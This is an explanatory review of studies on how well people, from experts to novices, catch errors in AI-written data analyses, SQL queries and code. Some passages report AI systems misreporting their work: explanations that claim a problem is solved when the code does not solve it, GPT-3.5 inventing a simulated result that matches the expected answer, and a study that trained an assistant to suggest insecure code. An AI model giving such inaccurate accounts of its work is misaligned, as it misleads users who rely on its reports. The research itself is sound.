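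A written explanation usually describes only one way of analysing the data, and other ways can lead to the opposite answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same scientific question in thousands of ways. Some analyses gave a positive result and others a negative one, depending on combinations of choices such as how to measure immigration. A reader who sees only one of these analyses cannot tell that another would have reversed the conclusion.

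Even experts tend to follow an agent's suggestions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) estimated the effect of a farm advice programme. They used Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). At four points they had two defensible choices, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would recommend. The agent made the best honest case for that choice, and the experts followed its recommendation 86% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

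Both options were defensible, so the trial measured deference to the agent rather than missed errors. Working with the agent may have improved the analyses. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, though this was not a randomised comparison. The report adds that the researchers want agents to present the strongest case for both options, or to ask for the user's view first. The first suggestion resembles Virk and Liu's alternatives, with arguments added. The second may not be enough, because experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

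Readers can also miss what an explanation leaves out, because there is no sentence to disagree with. Virk and Liu's participants flagged the AI's mistakes more often than its omissions, and none named the variables it should have added. Even when a tool points out a gap, people may not act on it. *MUSE* (2026) tested a system that warns people about likely mistakes in an AI agent's data analysis. The most common type, at 56%, was an unchecked assumption about the structure or meaning of the data. Another 12% involved judging a model on a single split of the data, as Llama had done when it chose a sales model. Users tended to act on warnings that came with a ready fix. They more often left warnings unresolved when these required knowledge of the subject, although a marketing manager could resolve some of those better than a programmer.

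Finally, many people have little interest in how an analysis was done. A marketing manager in the second survey thought decision-makers would rather see summary points, recommendations and "a far more visual set of reports". Users who compared AI-written analyses in *DSArena* (2026) chose "more accurate" as a reason for their preference in 48.5% of cases, "better charts" in 31.8% and "better code" in 18.2%. Accuracy clearly mattered to these users, but they may not have been able to recognise it.

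Charts may not solve this. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed people with little experience of data visualisation as they made charts with ChatGPT. Eight seemed to trust the charts because they looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws the participants hadn't recognised. One, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". Participants tried to check the data behind a chart only three times in the whole study. Several thought that explicit justifications would increase their trust, but this doesn't mean that justifications would help them find mistakes.

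Professionals weren't very thorough either when these tools were new. Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science*, watched 14 data scientists use the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. On average, they spent 302 seconds writing prompts and 24 seconds validating the code. The tasks were short and the participants could read the code, so 24 seconds may sometimes have been enough.

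### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The study did not look at AI-written code, but a fluent explanation of a sales model could likewise make a manager more willing to accept a wrong answer.

Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) review two other results that are more encouraging in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people think more deliberately before accepting advice, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when checking is worth the effort.

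The last result suggests why the bonus didn't help Virk and Liu's participants more. It increased the reward for finding mistakes, but checking was still hard. Participants had only the text, so they couldn't try another price, compare the forecasts with actual sales or see which weeks had the peaks. If they could have, they might have found more flaws for the same $6. The surveys also had no group that saw results without an explanation, so we can't tell from them whether the explanations made people more or less accepting.

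### Experts who had something to compare

People seem to do better when they can compare the AI's work with their own evidence. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.13, where guessing scores 0. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

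These experts had rated the videos themselves, so they already had an opinion about the right answer. A marketing manager reading about a random forest usually has no such opinion. Even with this advantage, the experts caught only 44% of the errors, and noticing a problem rarely led them to change their ratings. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating.

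Hugie and colleagues studied ten biologists who used Claude Science, an agent from Anthropic running on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, to analyse their own tissue images. Some were comfortable with code and two were not at all. None thought a full explanation and the code would be enough to trust a result they couldn't see, and all ten checked the images. One suspected that the agent had removed background signal incorrectly, compared its output with the original image and found that the agent had done it correctly.

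Knowledge of a subject can also help people explain an error away. In another biologist's analysis, the agent used an unsuitable method to find the edges of cells and flagged some cells as unusually large. The biologist decided that they were "just big cells", since size depends on the tissue. Later, in a questionnaire, the same biologist named large cells as a reason to doubt a result. Hugie and colleagues didn't measure how often the analyses were correct, so this example doesn't show how common such mistakes are. They also cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when those estimates agreed with their own initial mistakes.

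*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives lower figures for a person working alongside several AI agents. In three experiments, the human found 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Agents caught many of the others themselves, often by reading code and logs. The human's main contribution was to notice when a result made no physical sense. A sales manager could similarly question an analysis that shows the company's sales doubling in a week.

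Expertise may also affect how much work people delegate to AI. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill the same agent and hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to complete less of the test, break it into parts and examine the agent's output.

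### Newer models and less faithful explanations

Besides being small, Virk and Liu's surveys relied on the researchers to decide what counted as a flaw, apart from valid points that participants added. Some of the researchers' examples are closer to missed opportunities than mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B is also well behind today's models. A newer one might test the whole price range without being told to, which would leave managers with fewer flaws to find. On the other hand, nobody corrects a model's explanation before a manager reads it at work.

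*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examined the code and explanations written by 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one example, a child-welfare agency deciding which reports to investigate wants to predict how much danger each child would be in without an investigation. But its records include children who were investigated and got help, and who may have been safer as a result. A predictive model trained on all the records can learn that children like these are at low risk, and the agency may then screen out children it could have helped.

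One solution is to train the model only on children the agency did not investigate. This works if the records contain the information that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if some children of every relevant kind went without an investigation.

Without a hint in the request, the six older models never dealt with the problem in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. In another 57% of the newer models' responses (86 of 150), the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not solve the problem. Another AI model scored the responses, and it agreed with a human scorer less on some questions about the explanations than on the code.

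Whether a reader can notice the error depends on how the response describes its predictions. In one response, GPT-6 Astra openly described them as risk under the agency's past practices. This is an approach error, and a child-welfare worker who reads carefully could object to it. In other responses, the predictions were described as predicting the right thing when the code did not. This is an implementation error, which no reader could detect from the explanation alone. Zhang and Coston did not test how people responded to either kind of error, but a paragraph that correctly describes a problem could easily give the impression that the code has solved it.

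The newer models nearly always wrote suitable code when the request described, in ordinary language, the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions. A child-welfare worker could write that description without knowing any statistics. Similarly, a marketing manager could tell the AI that the company doesn't control its competitors' advertising, or that sales always jump before holidays. Virk and Liu's participants couldn't do this because they were judging answers to requests the researchers had written. They might not have thought of it anyway, since most of them overlooked the holidays even when looking for flaws.

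## Database users who check a query through step-by-step explanations

Virk and Liu corrected the AI's explanations before the marketing staff in their study read them, but nobody makes such corrections at work. For a database query, a program can use fixed rules to write the explanation from the query itself, so the text always matches the code.

A database stores information in linked tables, and most databases take requests in a language called SQL. In a text-to-SQL system, a person asks a question in ordinary language, an AI model writes the SQL query, and the database returns a table, often containing a single number. The database will run any valid query, even one that doesn't answer the question, so a wrong result usually looks as plausible as a right one.

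### A total that counts some orders twice

Suppose the wholesaler's manager has orders in one table and deliveries in another, and asks for the total value of the orders delivered to the North in March. The AI model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN deliveries ON deliveries.order_id = orders.id
WHERE orders.region = 'North'
  AND deliveries.date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
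```

The JOIN matches each delivery with its order. If an order went out in two lots, it matches two deliveries and appears twice:

| Order | Amount | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 March |
| 1 | 500 | 10 March |
| 2 | 300 | 5 March |

The query returns 1,300, but the two orders are worth 800. The mistake is harder to see with more orders. If the correct total is 48,210 and the query counts orders worth 2,100 twice because they shipped in two lots, the manager sees 50,310, which is believable but about 4% too high.

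In a month without split deliveries, the same query gives the right total. *SpotIt* (2025) gives a medical example of this, in which two queries both count 2 patients in a test database. One of them can count duplicates, so it could give a different answer on other data. Comparing its result with a known answer would not have exposed this flaw.

### Sentences made from the query

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, describe a research system called STEPS that explains queries by rule. It first splits the query into clauses, such as the one that filters rows. It then translates each clause with fixed phrases, so that SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". Finally, it puts the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out, which differs from the order in which people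 write them. For the manager's query, the result would be roughly:

1. Merge the data in table orders and table deliveries.
2. Keep the records where the region is North and the date is between 1 March and 31 March.
3. Return the sum of the amounts.

No language model writes these sentences, so they always match the query. If the AI had left the region out of the query, step 2 would not mention it.

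Users can still miss a mistake when the explanation is faithful to the query. All three steps sound like what the manager wanted, but the word "merge" doesn't show that some orders will appear twice. A step that keeps orders whose status "is not cancelled" would also drop every order with a missing status, because SQL does not treat a comparison with a missing value as true.

Alternatively, a model can write the explanation. In *IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo turned each query back into a question worded like the user's own. One user question was how many different left-handed winners had played in a tennis championship. The restated question added that their opponents were not left-handed, which revealed an extra condition in the query.

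Yan and colleagues checked 30 explanations that a model wrote for wrong queries. Only one misdescribed its query, but only 15 of the other 29 revealed the error, so omissions were a bigger problem than inaccuracies. Rules that translate every clause leave out less but produce a longer text.

Ordinary chat was less reliable. When people asked GPT-3.5 to simulate running the code, it sometimes made up a result that matched the expected answer, and people who relied on these simulations usually failed the task. Written answers can also be wrong after a query has run. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) lists as one possible failure an answer that quotes a number found in none of the returned rows.

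### Changing one step

STEPS also lets people correct a query by editing its explanation. In *SQLucid*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) built a fuller interface on top of STEPS. They illustrate it with Alice, an imaginary social scientist who wants to find the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022 and the airport with the most flights to it.

The explanation has two parts. The first describes how the query finds the most popular destination, and includes the step "Keep the records where month is January". Alice changes this to "between January and March" and adds a step for the year 2022. The system then updates only the parts of the query that correspond to her edits. Fixed rules handle simple edits, such as replacing a column name. For harder ones, a small neural model writes a new clause from the edited sentence. The model produced exactly the intended clause in 90.6% of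 tests, so Alice needs to read the new explanation too.

SQLucid can also show the table after each step, much like ColDeco's helper columns. For the wholesaler's query, the table after step 2 would show order 1 twice. When the user points at a column name in the explanation, SQLucid highlights that column in the database.

The example ends with Alice convinced the result is right. But the second part of the query, which counts each airport's flights to the chosen destination, has no date filter. If Alice wanted flights from that quarter only, the repaired query is still wrong.

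### Choosing among candidate queries

Researchers tested rule-generated explanations on non-experts before large language models were widely used. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, recruited 35 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and required no technical background. An older kind of translation program, trained on questions about Wikipedia tables, proposed seven queries for each of 405 questions. The workers saw a sentence explaining each query and the table cells it used, highlighted in different ways. They then chose the query they thought was right or answered that none was.

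For example, one question asked for the last year a football team played in the USL A-League. One candidate query took the latest year among the rows for that league. Another took the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the "Open Cup" column. Both returned 2004, so users could tell the queries apart only by reading the explanations.

The workers gave the right response 78.4% of the time. They chose a correct query for 44.6% of the questions, while the program's first choice was correct for 37.1%. The workers could have reached at most 56%, because the other sets of seven queries contained no correct one.

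These figures also imply that the workers picked a wrong query in about 23% of the cases where no correct one was available. They found the correct query about 80% of the time when there was one. These results are fairly good for people with no training, although each question involved only one table, so the workers had no joins to misunderstand.

The highlights saved time. In a comparison of two groups of ten workers, those who had both highlights and sentences took an average of 16 minutes for 20 questions, while those who had only sentences took 25 minutes. The two groups were equally accurate.

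### Editable steps against two older tools

Tian and colleagues compared STEPS, and later SQLucid, with two earlier tools, MISP and DIY. MISP asks the user questions, such as whether a certain column belongs in the query. DIY, which Narechania and colleagues presented in 2021, explains a query in steps, shows the result of each step on a small sample of the database, and lets users replace parts of the query from drop-down menus. The original study of DIY reported no completion rates or times.

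The STEPS study had 24 participants from Purdue University, 10 of whom had never used SQL. The SQLucid study had 30 students, 15 of whom had never used it. Participants used all three tools in their study and had ten minutes with each to attempt eight tasks from Spider, a standard collection of database questions, but could skip tasks.

| Tool | How users correct a query | Tasks finished (STEPS study) | Share of these correct | Tasks finished (SQLucid study) | Share of these correct |
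|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | Answer questions | 3.0 | 57% | 3.0 | 56% |
| DIY | Choose from menus | 5.4 | 68% | 5.4 | 67% |
| STEPS or SQLucid | Edit the steps | 6.7 | 86% | 6.6 | 85% |

The two studies may share some data, so they may not be independent evidence. Besides the matching numbers in the table, both report an average session of 79 minutes, and both quote, in almost the same words, a participant labelled P12 who hoped to learn SQL with the tool.

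Neither study found a significant effect of SQL expertise on performance with the editable steps. This is encouraging for non-programmers, but the STEPS study had only four fluent SQL users, and they couldn't edit the SQL directly, which removed much of their advantage. Tian and colleagues also report that expertise made little difference with MISP or DIY, so the result was not specific to STEPS.

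In the SQLucid study, participants rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 with SQLucid, 5.3 with DIY and 3.8 with MISP. Accuracy followed the same order, but 6.4 is very high when 15% of the finished queries were wrong. A second study, with eight people, compared SQLucid with versions that lacked some of its features. Accuracy was 81.6% with the written steps alone and 84.3% with the highlighting and intermediate tables added. People finished more tasks with the extra features (6.4 instead of 4.9) and felt significantly more confident, but the study was too small to show whether the intermediate tables help people catch mistakes.

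### Catching mistakes or repairing them

A finished query can be wrong because the user never noticed a mistake or because the user noticed it and repaired it badly, and the accuracy figures combine the two. DIY users might see that a filter was missing but have no menu for adding one, and 11 of the 24 participants in the STEPS study complained that DIY's menus limited what they could change. Fourteen said they found it hard to understand and check queries with MISP or DIY, which is a difficulty in judging queries rather than repairing them.

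Yan and colleagues' experiment separates the two a little better, because every query started out wrong. Twenty undergraduates completed it, all of them beginners at programming and 18 with no database experience. Ten used ordinary chat with GPT-3.5-turbo, and ten used IntelliExplain, which showed them the restated question and the query's results and prompted them to say what was wrong.

The success rate for SQL rose from 10% with chat to 22% with IntelliExplain. People offered corrections in only slightly more conversations, up from 52% to 57%, but the accuracy of their corrections rose from 38% to about 53%. The restated questions seem to have helped people describe mistakes more than notice them. Even with this help, participants failed at nearly four in five tasks, though they knowingly gave up on some of these.

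A small experiment in which participants judged queries but did not have to repair them supports the same conclusion. In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023) asked four software engineers who were not SQL experts whether complex queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. Half of the queries were wrong. The engineers saw some queries in SQL and others as numbered plans, in which each line performs one simple operation.

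| | SQL | Numbered plan |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts overall | 34% | 67% |
| Wrong queries rejected | 50% | 53% |
| Correct queries accepted | 25% | 79% |

The plans doubled the share of queries the engineers judged correctly, but almost all of the gain came from correct queries they had rejected when reading the SQL. The engineers still accepted about half of the incorrect queries. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the plans were also a kind of code. Still, a clear list of steps could easily make non-programmers more willing to accept queries without making them better at finding the faulty ones.

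*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) has a more hopeful result with DecoVal, a system that splits a query into blocks for people to judge separately. Unlike STEPS, DecoVal states what each block is supposed to do, so people have a requirement to compare it against. In one task, people who checked the whole query missed the error in three of five attempts, while those who checked blocks caught it in all five. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test. The participants had all taken a database course and could read the SQL in each block.

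Comparing alternatives may not help much with the subtlest faults. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), 12 people with varying knowledge of SQL worked with groups of possible queries for the same question. They had particular trouble explaining how the groups differed when the difference was a subtle filter or the queries involved many joins.

There is good evidence that editable steps make queries easier to repair, and weaker evidence that they help people notice faults. An explanation probably helps with both when the fault is plain in its wording, such as when it says "January" but the user asked about a quarter.

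### Newer models and quietly wrong queries

STEPS and SQLucid used SmBoP, a model that predates today's chatbots. In the SQLucid study, SmBoP's first query was correct in only 48% of tasks. If this was also true of the tasks people finished, about half of these began with a wrong query and 15% ended with one. People would then have failed to notice or fix nearly three in ten of the wrong queries. However, they had good reason to be suspicious, since so many queries were wrong.

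By 2023, systems built on GPT-4 answered about 85% of the questions in the Spider benchmark correctly, and models have improved a great deal since. A user today may see many correct queries before a wrong one, so noticing the rare mistake has become more important, while being able to repair it easily matters less than it did.

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) studied 20 data professionals and graduate students who already knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool, built on GPT-4o, that showed its SQL and let them edit it. The other ten wrote queries by hand. Everyone got the same 12 tasks, with hints about which columns to use.

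The AI users were 31% faster but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 14 points when one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded. Of the AI users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result.

One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten AI users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname and returned 39 instead of 21. A step-by-step explanation would have shown them that the query kept names containing "Adam", but they would still have had to realize that surnames could match too.

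Users' satisfaction was a poor indicator of correctness. Four of the AI users left usable recordings of their comments. They said something positive on 23 tasks, and 10 of those tasks ended with a wrong answer.

The main question Ipeirotis and Zheng leave for later work is "when the model produces a quietly wrong query, do users catch it?" They propose planting wrong queries and counting how many people notice, including people who can't read SQL at all. DecoVal's experiment does part of this, but its participants could read SQL. The crowd workers of 2018 still provide some of the most direct evidence about people who can't, though they judged a much simpler kind of query.

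An earlier study by Ning and colleagues, which Ipeirotis and Zheng describe, also gives reason for caution. It compared a step-by-step view, a diagram and a dialogue with editing the AI's SQL directly, and found no significant difference in speed or accuracy. Ning and colleagues attributed this mainly to their use of harder errors, taken from the best models of the time. Participants who weren't SQL experts did find the steps more useful.

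The mistakes of newer models may also be harder to see in an explanation. *PV-SQL* (2026) analysed failed queries from six language models, using GPT-4o to sort the errors into types. Only about a third were errors in putting the query together. Misunderstanding the question or the database was a major source of the rest. A restated question can expose a misunderstanding of the question, but it is less helpful when the model has misunderstood the database. If a column uses -1 to mean "unknown", for instance, a query that adds up the column will treat each -1 as a real amount, but "Return the sum of the amounts" will still describe the query accurately.

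### Programs longer than one query

SQL is unusually easy to explain with fixed rules because it has a small set of operations, and nearly every step turns one table into another, producing intermediate tables that can be displayed. Even so, the rules in STEPS cover only queries that read data, and only the SQL keywords found in the Spider dataset.

Explaining a few hundred lines of ordinary code step by step would take a few hundred sentences. In Yan and colleagues' study, half of the people who used plain chat found its line-by-line explanations too long or complex, even though the exercises were short. A summary is easier to read but leaves out details. When GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of 30 faulty Python programs, all the descriptions were accurate, but a third did not reveal the error.

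IntelliExplain raised the success rate for Python exercises from 26% to 52%. But for these tasks it also ran the code and displayed the output, which participants could compare with the correct answers. Seven of the ten compared these first and turned to the explanation when they didn't match. Someone building a new program seldom has correct answers to compare against, so this result doesn't show how much explanations alone would help.

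Tian and colleagues expect editable explanations to work for other programs that divide naturally into small steps, such as those that reorganise data or automate websites, but they have not tested this. The manager's sales page might partly fit this description if an agent built it from several queries and explained each one. Every explanation could be correct even if one query grouped orders by the month they were placed and another by the month they were delivered. To notice the conflict, the manager would have to compare steps across explanations. This could be hard, since the engineers in Eyal and colleagues' experiment often misjudged a single plan of five to seven lines.

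## Beginning students who can read a little of the code

Explaining every line works for a single query but not for a whole program, so it would help if people could learn just enough programming to check the important parts. Students who have finished one programming course are a good test of this idea. They know about loops, lists and functions, and the programs in their exercises are short enough to work through by hand.

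### Predicting what a short program will do

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each student did five tasks. In each one, they first read a description of a function (a small program that takes an input and returns an output) and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read code for the same problem and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. The code came from Code Llama, a strong open model when the researchers designed the study in mid-2024, and was wrong in half the tasks.

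Students passed each part only if all three of their predictions were right. They passed 59.3% of the descriptions and 32.5% of the programs. When each prediction is counted separately, they were right about 81% of the time for descriptions and 46% for programs.

Students who had passed the description then passed the code 42% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had not. Knowing what a program should do helped, but it often wasn't enough. Students also did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

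One problem asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. A faulty version had three steps, each with a comment (a note in ordinary language that the computer ignores). Here is what it does to an invented list:

| Comment | Code | List after this step |
|---|---|---|
| | | cat, dog, ant |
| reverse the words | `words = [word[::-1] for word in words]` | tac, god, tna |
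| sort the words | `words.sort()` | god, tac, tna |
| reverse the words again | the first line again | dog, cat, ant |

The right answer is "god, tac, tna", but the code's last step reverses the words again. A student who assumed that the code worked would predict "god, tac, tna" for both the description and the code, and would be wrong about the code. In this version, even someone who can't read Python could find the mistake from the comments, because they mention a second reversal that isn't in the description.

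Zi and colleagues asked students what the code would output, not whether it was correct, so the 32.5% doesn't measure how often students could tell right programs from wrong ones. Half of the students (16) described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description. A student like this would fail the task but might still refuse to use the program.

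### Three obstacles

The most common difficulty was unfamiliar code. Eighteen students came across Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word. One had "never seen two colons used like that before". Thirteen didn't know some of the built-in functions, and seven had trouble with basic concepts. Zi and colleagues point out that the model usually wrote compact code in the style of experienced Python programmers, a style that first courses rarely teach.

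English was also an obstacle when students worked from the descriptions. The seven students who grew up without English predicted 68% of the outputs correctly from the descriptions, compared with 82% for those raised with English and another language and 88% for those raised with English alone. The three groups did not differ detectably on the code. Difficulty with English could matter more for non-programmers, who depend on ordinary language both to make a request and to check the result.

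The third obstacle was automation bias, which here meant assuming that the code did what it should. The researchers had told all 32 students that the code might contain bugs, but 29 of them at least once gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work.

This is suggestive, but "at least once" is easy to reach when each student made about seven predictions for faulty programs. Students who couldn't follow the code still had to enter a prediction, and the expected output was a sensible guess because half of the programs were correct. Zi and colleagues offer automation bias only as a hypothesis.

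Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests why the assumption is hard to give up. A language model writes whatever is likely to come next, so its mistakes tend to look plausible. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, and a reviewer can approve code wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis is writing about professional programmers and argues this without new data.

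### Natural errors and planted ones

Current models usually solve first-course exercises correctly, which gives students little reason to read the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) responded by planting errors in the code. They studied 917 students in a first course on the C language at the University of Auckland, who asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write code for up to five exercises. They recorded 2,636 sessions, each one student's work on one exercise, and 6,071 turns in which a student had faulty code to deal with.

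When a student sent a request, the system ran the model's code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. The researchers call these errors natural bugs, and they often came from unclear or incomplete requests. If the code passed, the system had the same model add a small, realistic bug, checked that the altered program still ran but failed the tests, and gave that version to the student. In an exercise on counting negative numbers, for example, one planted bug changed `count++` to `count += 2`, which counted every negative number twice. In about 7% of turns, the system found no suitable bug and the student received the correct code.

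The two kinds of error led to different responses. These figures are for sessions in which the AI's first reply contained faulty code:

| | Natural error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the AI again | 52% | 31% |
| Students who edited the code | 45% | 68% |
| Success after asking again | 43% | 88% |
| Success after editing | 63% | 92% |
| Typical (median) size of an edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

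Students more often repaired planted errors by hand, usually with a tiny change. After natural errors, they more often revised the request, for instance by adding a requirement or correcting the function's signature, which specifies its name, inputs and output type.

The gap in success rates is weak evidence about which errors are harder to find, because students received a planted error only if their request had produced correct code. "Success after asking again" means that the AI's next program passed the tests before the system planted another bug in it, so the 88% mostly reflects how often a good request works again. Students solved the hardest exercise, adding binary numbers, in only 51% of sessions, and nearly all the errors they met there were natural. The difference in what students did next was clear in two exercises, undetectable in two others and impossible to test in the fifth.

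The researchers had warned students to expect mistakes, and the system showed them the failed tests, so this study's results are about locating and repairing errors rather than noticing them. Being able to read a little code seems to help with locating and repairing errors, since most students who edited the code succeeded. But about 64% of students agreed that they understood their own code better than the AI's, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

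A non-programmer could only have asked again, which fixed natural errors just 32% of the time across all turns. Non-programmers might do worse, because they wouldn't know how to correct a signature. With a planted error, they might not know the program was miscounting unless they tried it on a few numbers.

### Students who distrusted the code and used it anyway

Suspicion might protect people who can't find errors by reading, if it led them to get help or ask for safer code. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared what students thought about the security of AI-written code with what they did when they received some. All 61 participants had at least two years of programming experience and were taking an undergraduate security class, and 51 had already completed other security coursework, so they were not beginners.

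In a survey, 31 students (50.8%) distrusted the security of AI-written code, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it. Two of those who trusted it said they did so because the code worked.

The students then did two Python tasks with an AI assistant, and the instructions didn't mention security. Without telling them, the researchers had trained the assistant, a version of an older model called CodeGen, to suggest insecure code. For the first task, encrypting and decrypting data, it suggested a method called ECB. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original can remain visible. For the second, running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add their own commands. Both suggestions ran without errors.

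In the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted the insecure method, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted such code. Two of the three who avoided it had named a secure method in their request, and the third replaced the suggestion. In the second task, only one student removed the dangerous setting.

Park and colleagues note that all three students who avoided ECB had expressed distrust, and they see distrust as a first step towards safer behaviour. Three students are very little evidence for this, since all three would come from the distrustful half about one time in eight even if distrust made no difference. The study also had no group working without the altered assistant, so some students might have chosen ECB on their own.

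The gap between the students' attitudes and behaviour may exist partly because the tasks didn't remind them to look for flaws. Students can also distrust AI-written code in general without knowing which line to change. After receiving a report on the flaws in their code, 21 students answered the trust question again, and the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. Park and colleagues did not test whether these students then wrote safer code.

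### Comments and tidiness as signals

Comments are the easiest part of a program for a non-programmer to read. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-written files contain more comments than files written by people. If comments make code seem more likely to be correct, AI-written code will often benefit.

To test this, researchers could show non-programmers correct and faulty programs, with and without comments, and ask which were correct. None of the experiments described here did so. They tested programmers or computing students, and most measured whether people liked, understood or used the code. Kaufman and Murali came closest by varying the comments beside AI-written statements about code, but their participants were Python programmers.

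In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), 91 participants saw answers on an imitation of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They rated code with comments as more helpful than code without. Novices preferred comments grouped in a block to comments scattered between the lines. An answer's score and its position on the page had no significant effect on the ratings.

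Whether comments help people understand code is less clear. *The Effect Of Comments On Program Comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2025) tracked the eye movements of 20 computer science students as they read 12 short Java programs. Comments lowered a combined score for accuracy and speed by as much as 30% on some programs and raised it by as much as 34% on others. The students still rated comments positively. They mostly read the code before the comments, which a non-programmer who can't read code couldn't do.

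Börstler and Paech (2016), in *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, found a similar gap between impression and understanding. In their experiment with 104 students, comments affected how readable the code seemed but not how well the students understood it. But Sampaio and Sampaio (2024), in *Replication of a Study about the Impact of Method Chaining and Comments*, found that comments affected understanding but not apparent readability, so it would be unwise to rely on either result alone.

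Comments can also affect how much people revise their code to match an AI's. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 people with JavaScript experience to solve a programming problem, then gave them a solution written by ChatGPT 4 and let them revise their own. Those given a solution with comments ended up with code more like the AI's than those given one without, by about a third of a standard deviation. This modest effect did not depend detectably on expertise. Every AI solution was correct, so the study did not test whether comments also lead people to copy faulty code, which would be harmful.

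Comments don't always make code more persuasive. In *Would you fix this code for me?*, 51 experienced C programmers judged code repairs. Their trust depended on whether they thought a person or an automated tool had made the repair, but comments at the top of the code had no significant effect on it.

Zi and colleagues showed students correct and faulty programs, with and without comments, and found no significant effect of comments on how well students predicted the output. Four students complained of too few comments and five of too many. With only 32 students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

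There is even less evidence about variable names, length and formatting. None of these experiments varied them to see whether they affect how likely people think the code is to be correct. Figl and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wiese and colleagues in which people found code written in an expert style more elegant, but not necessarily easier to understand. Zi and colleagues' students often found such code strange, so beginners might distrust a style that reassures professionals.

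For a non-programmer, a comment is another written explanation, with the same weakness as the others. Suppose a line in the wholesaler's program has the comment "leave out cancelled orders" but removes orders marked "pending". The comment describes what the manager wanted, and only the code shows the mistake. People write misleading comments too. Figl and colleagues describe a study of 899 comments in three Java projects in which misleading comments were among the most common problems.

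### From students to people who read no code

Non-programmers would probably do worse than these students at predicting what code will do. The students could follow at least some of the code, and Zi and colleagues' programs were only a few lines long, while a working application may have hundreds or thousands. In both studies of beginners, researchers also warned the students about bugs, which is more encouragement to look for mistakes than most people get.

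It isn't clear how quickly a little more experience helps. In Zi and colleagues' study, students who had programmed before the course predicted 48% of the code's outputs correctly, compared with 44% for those who hadn't. The difference was not significant, though all of these students were still beginners.

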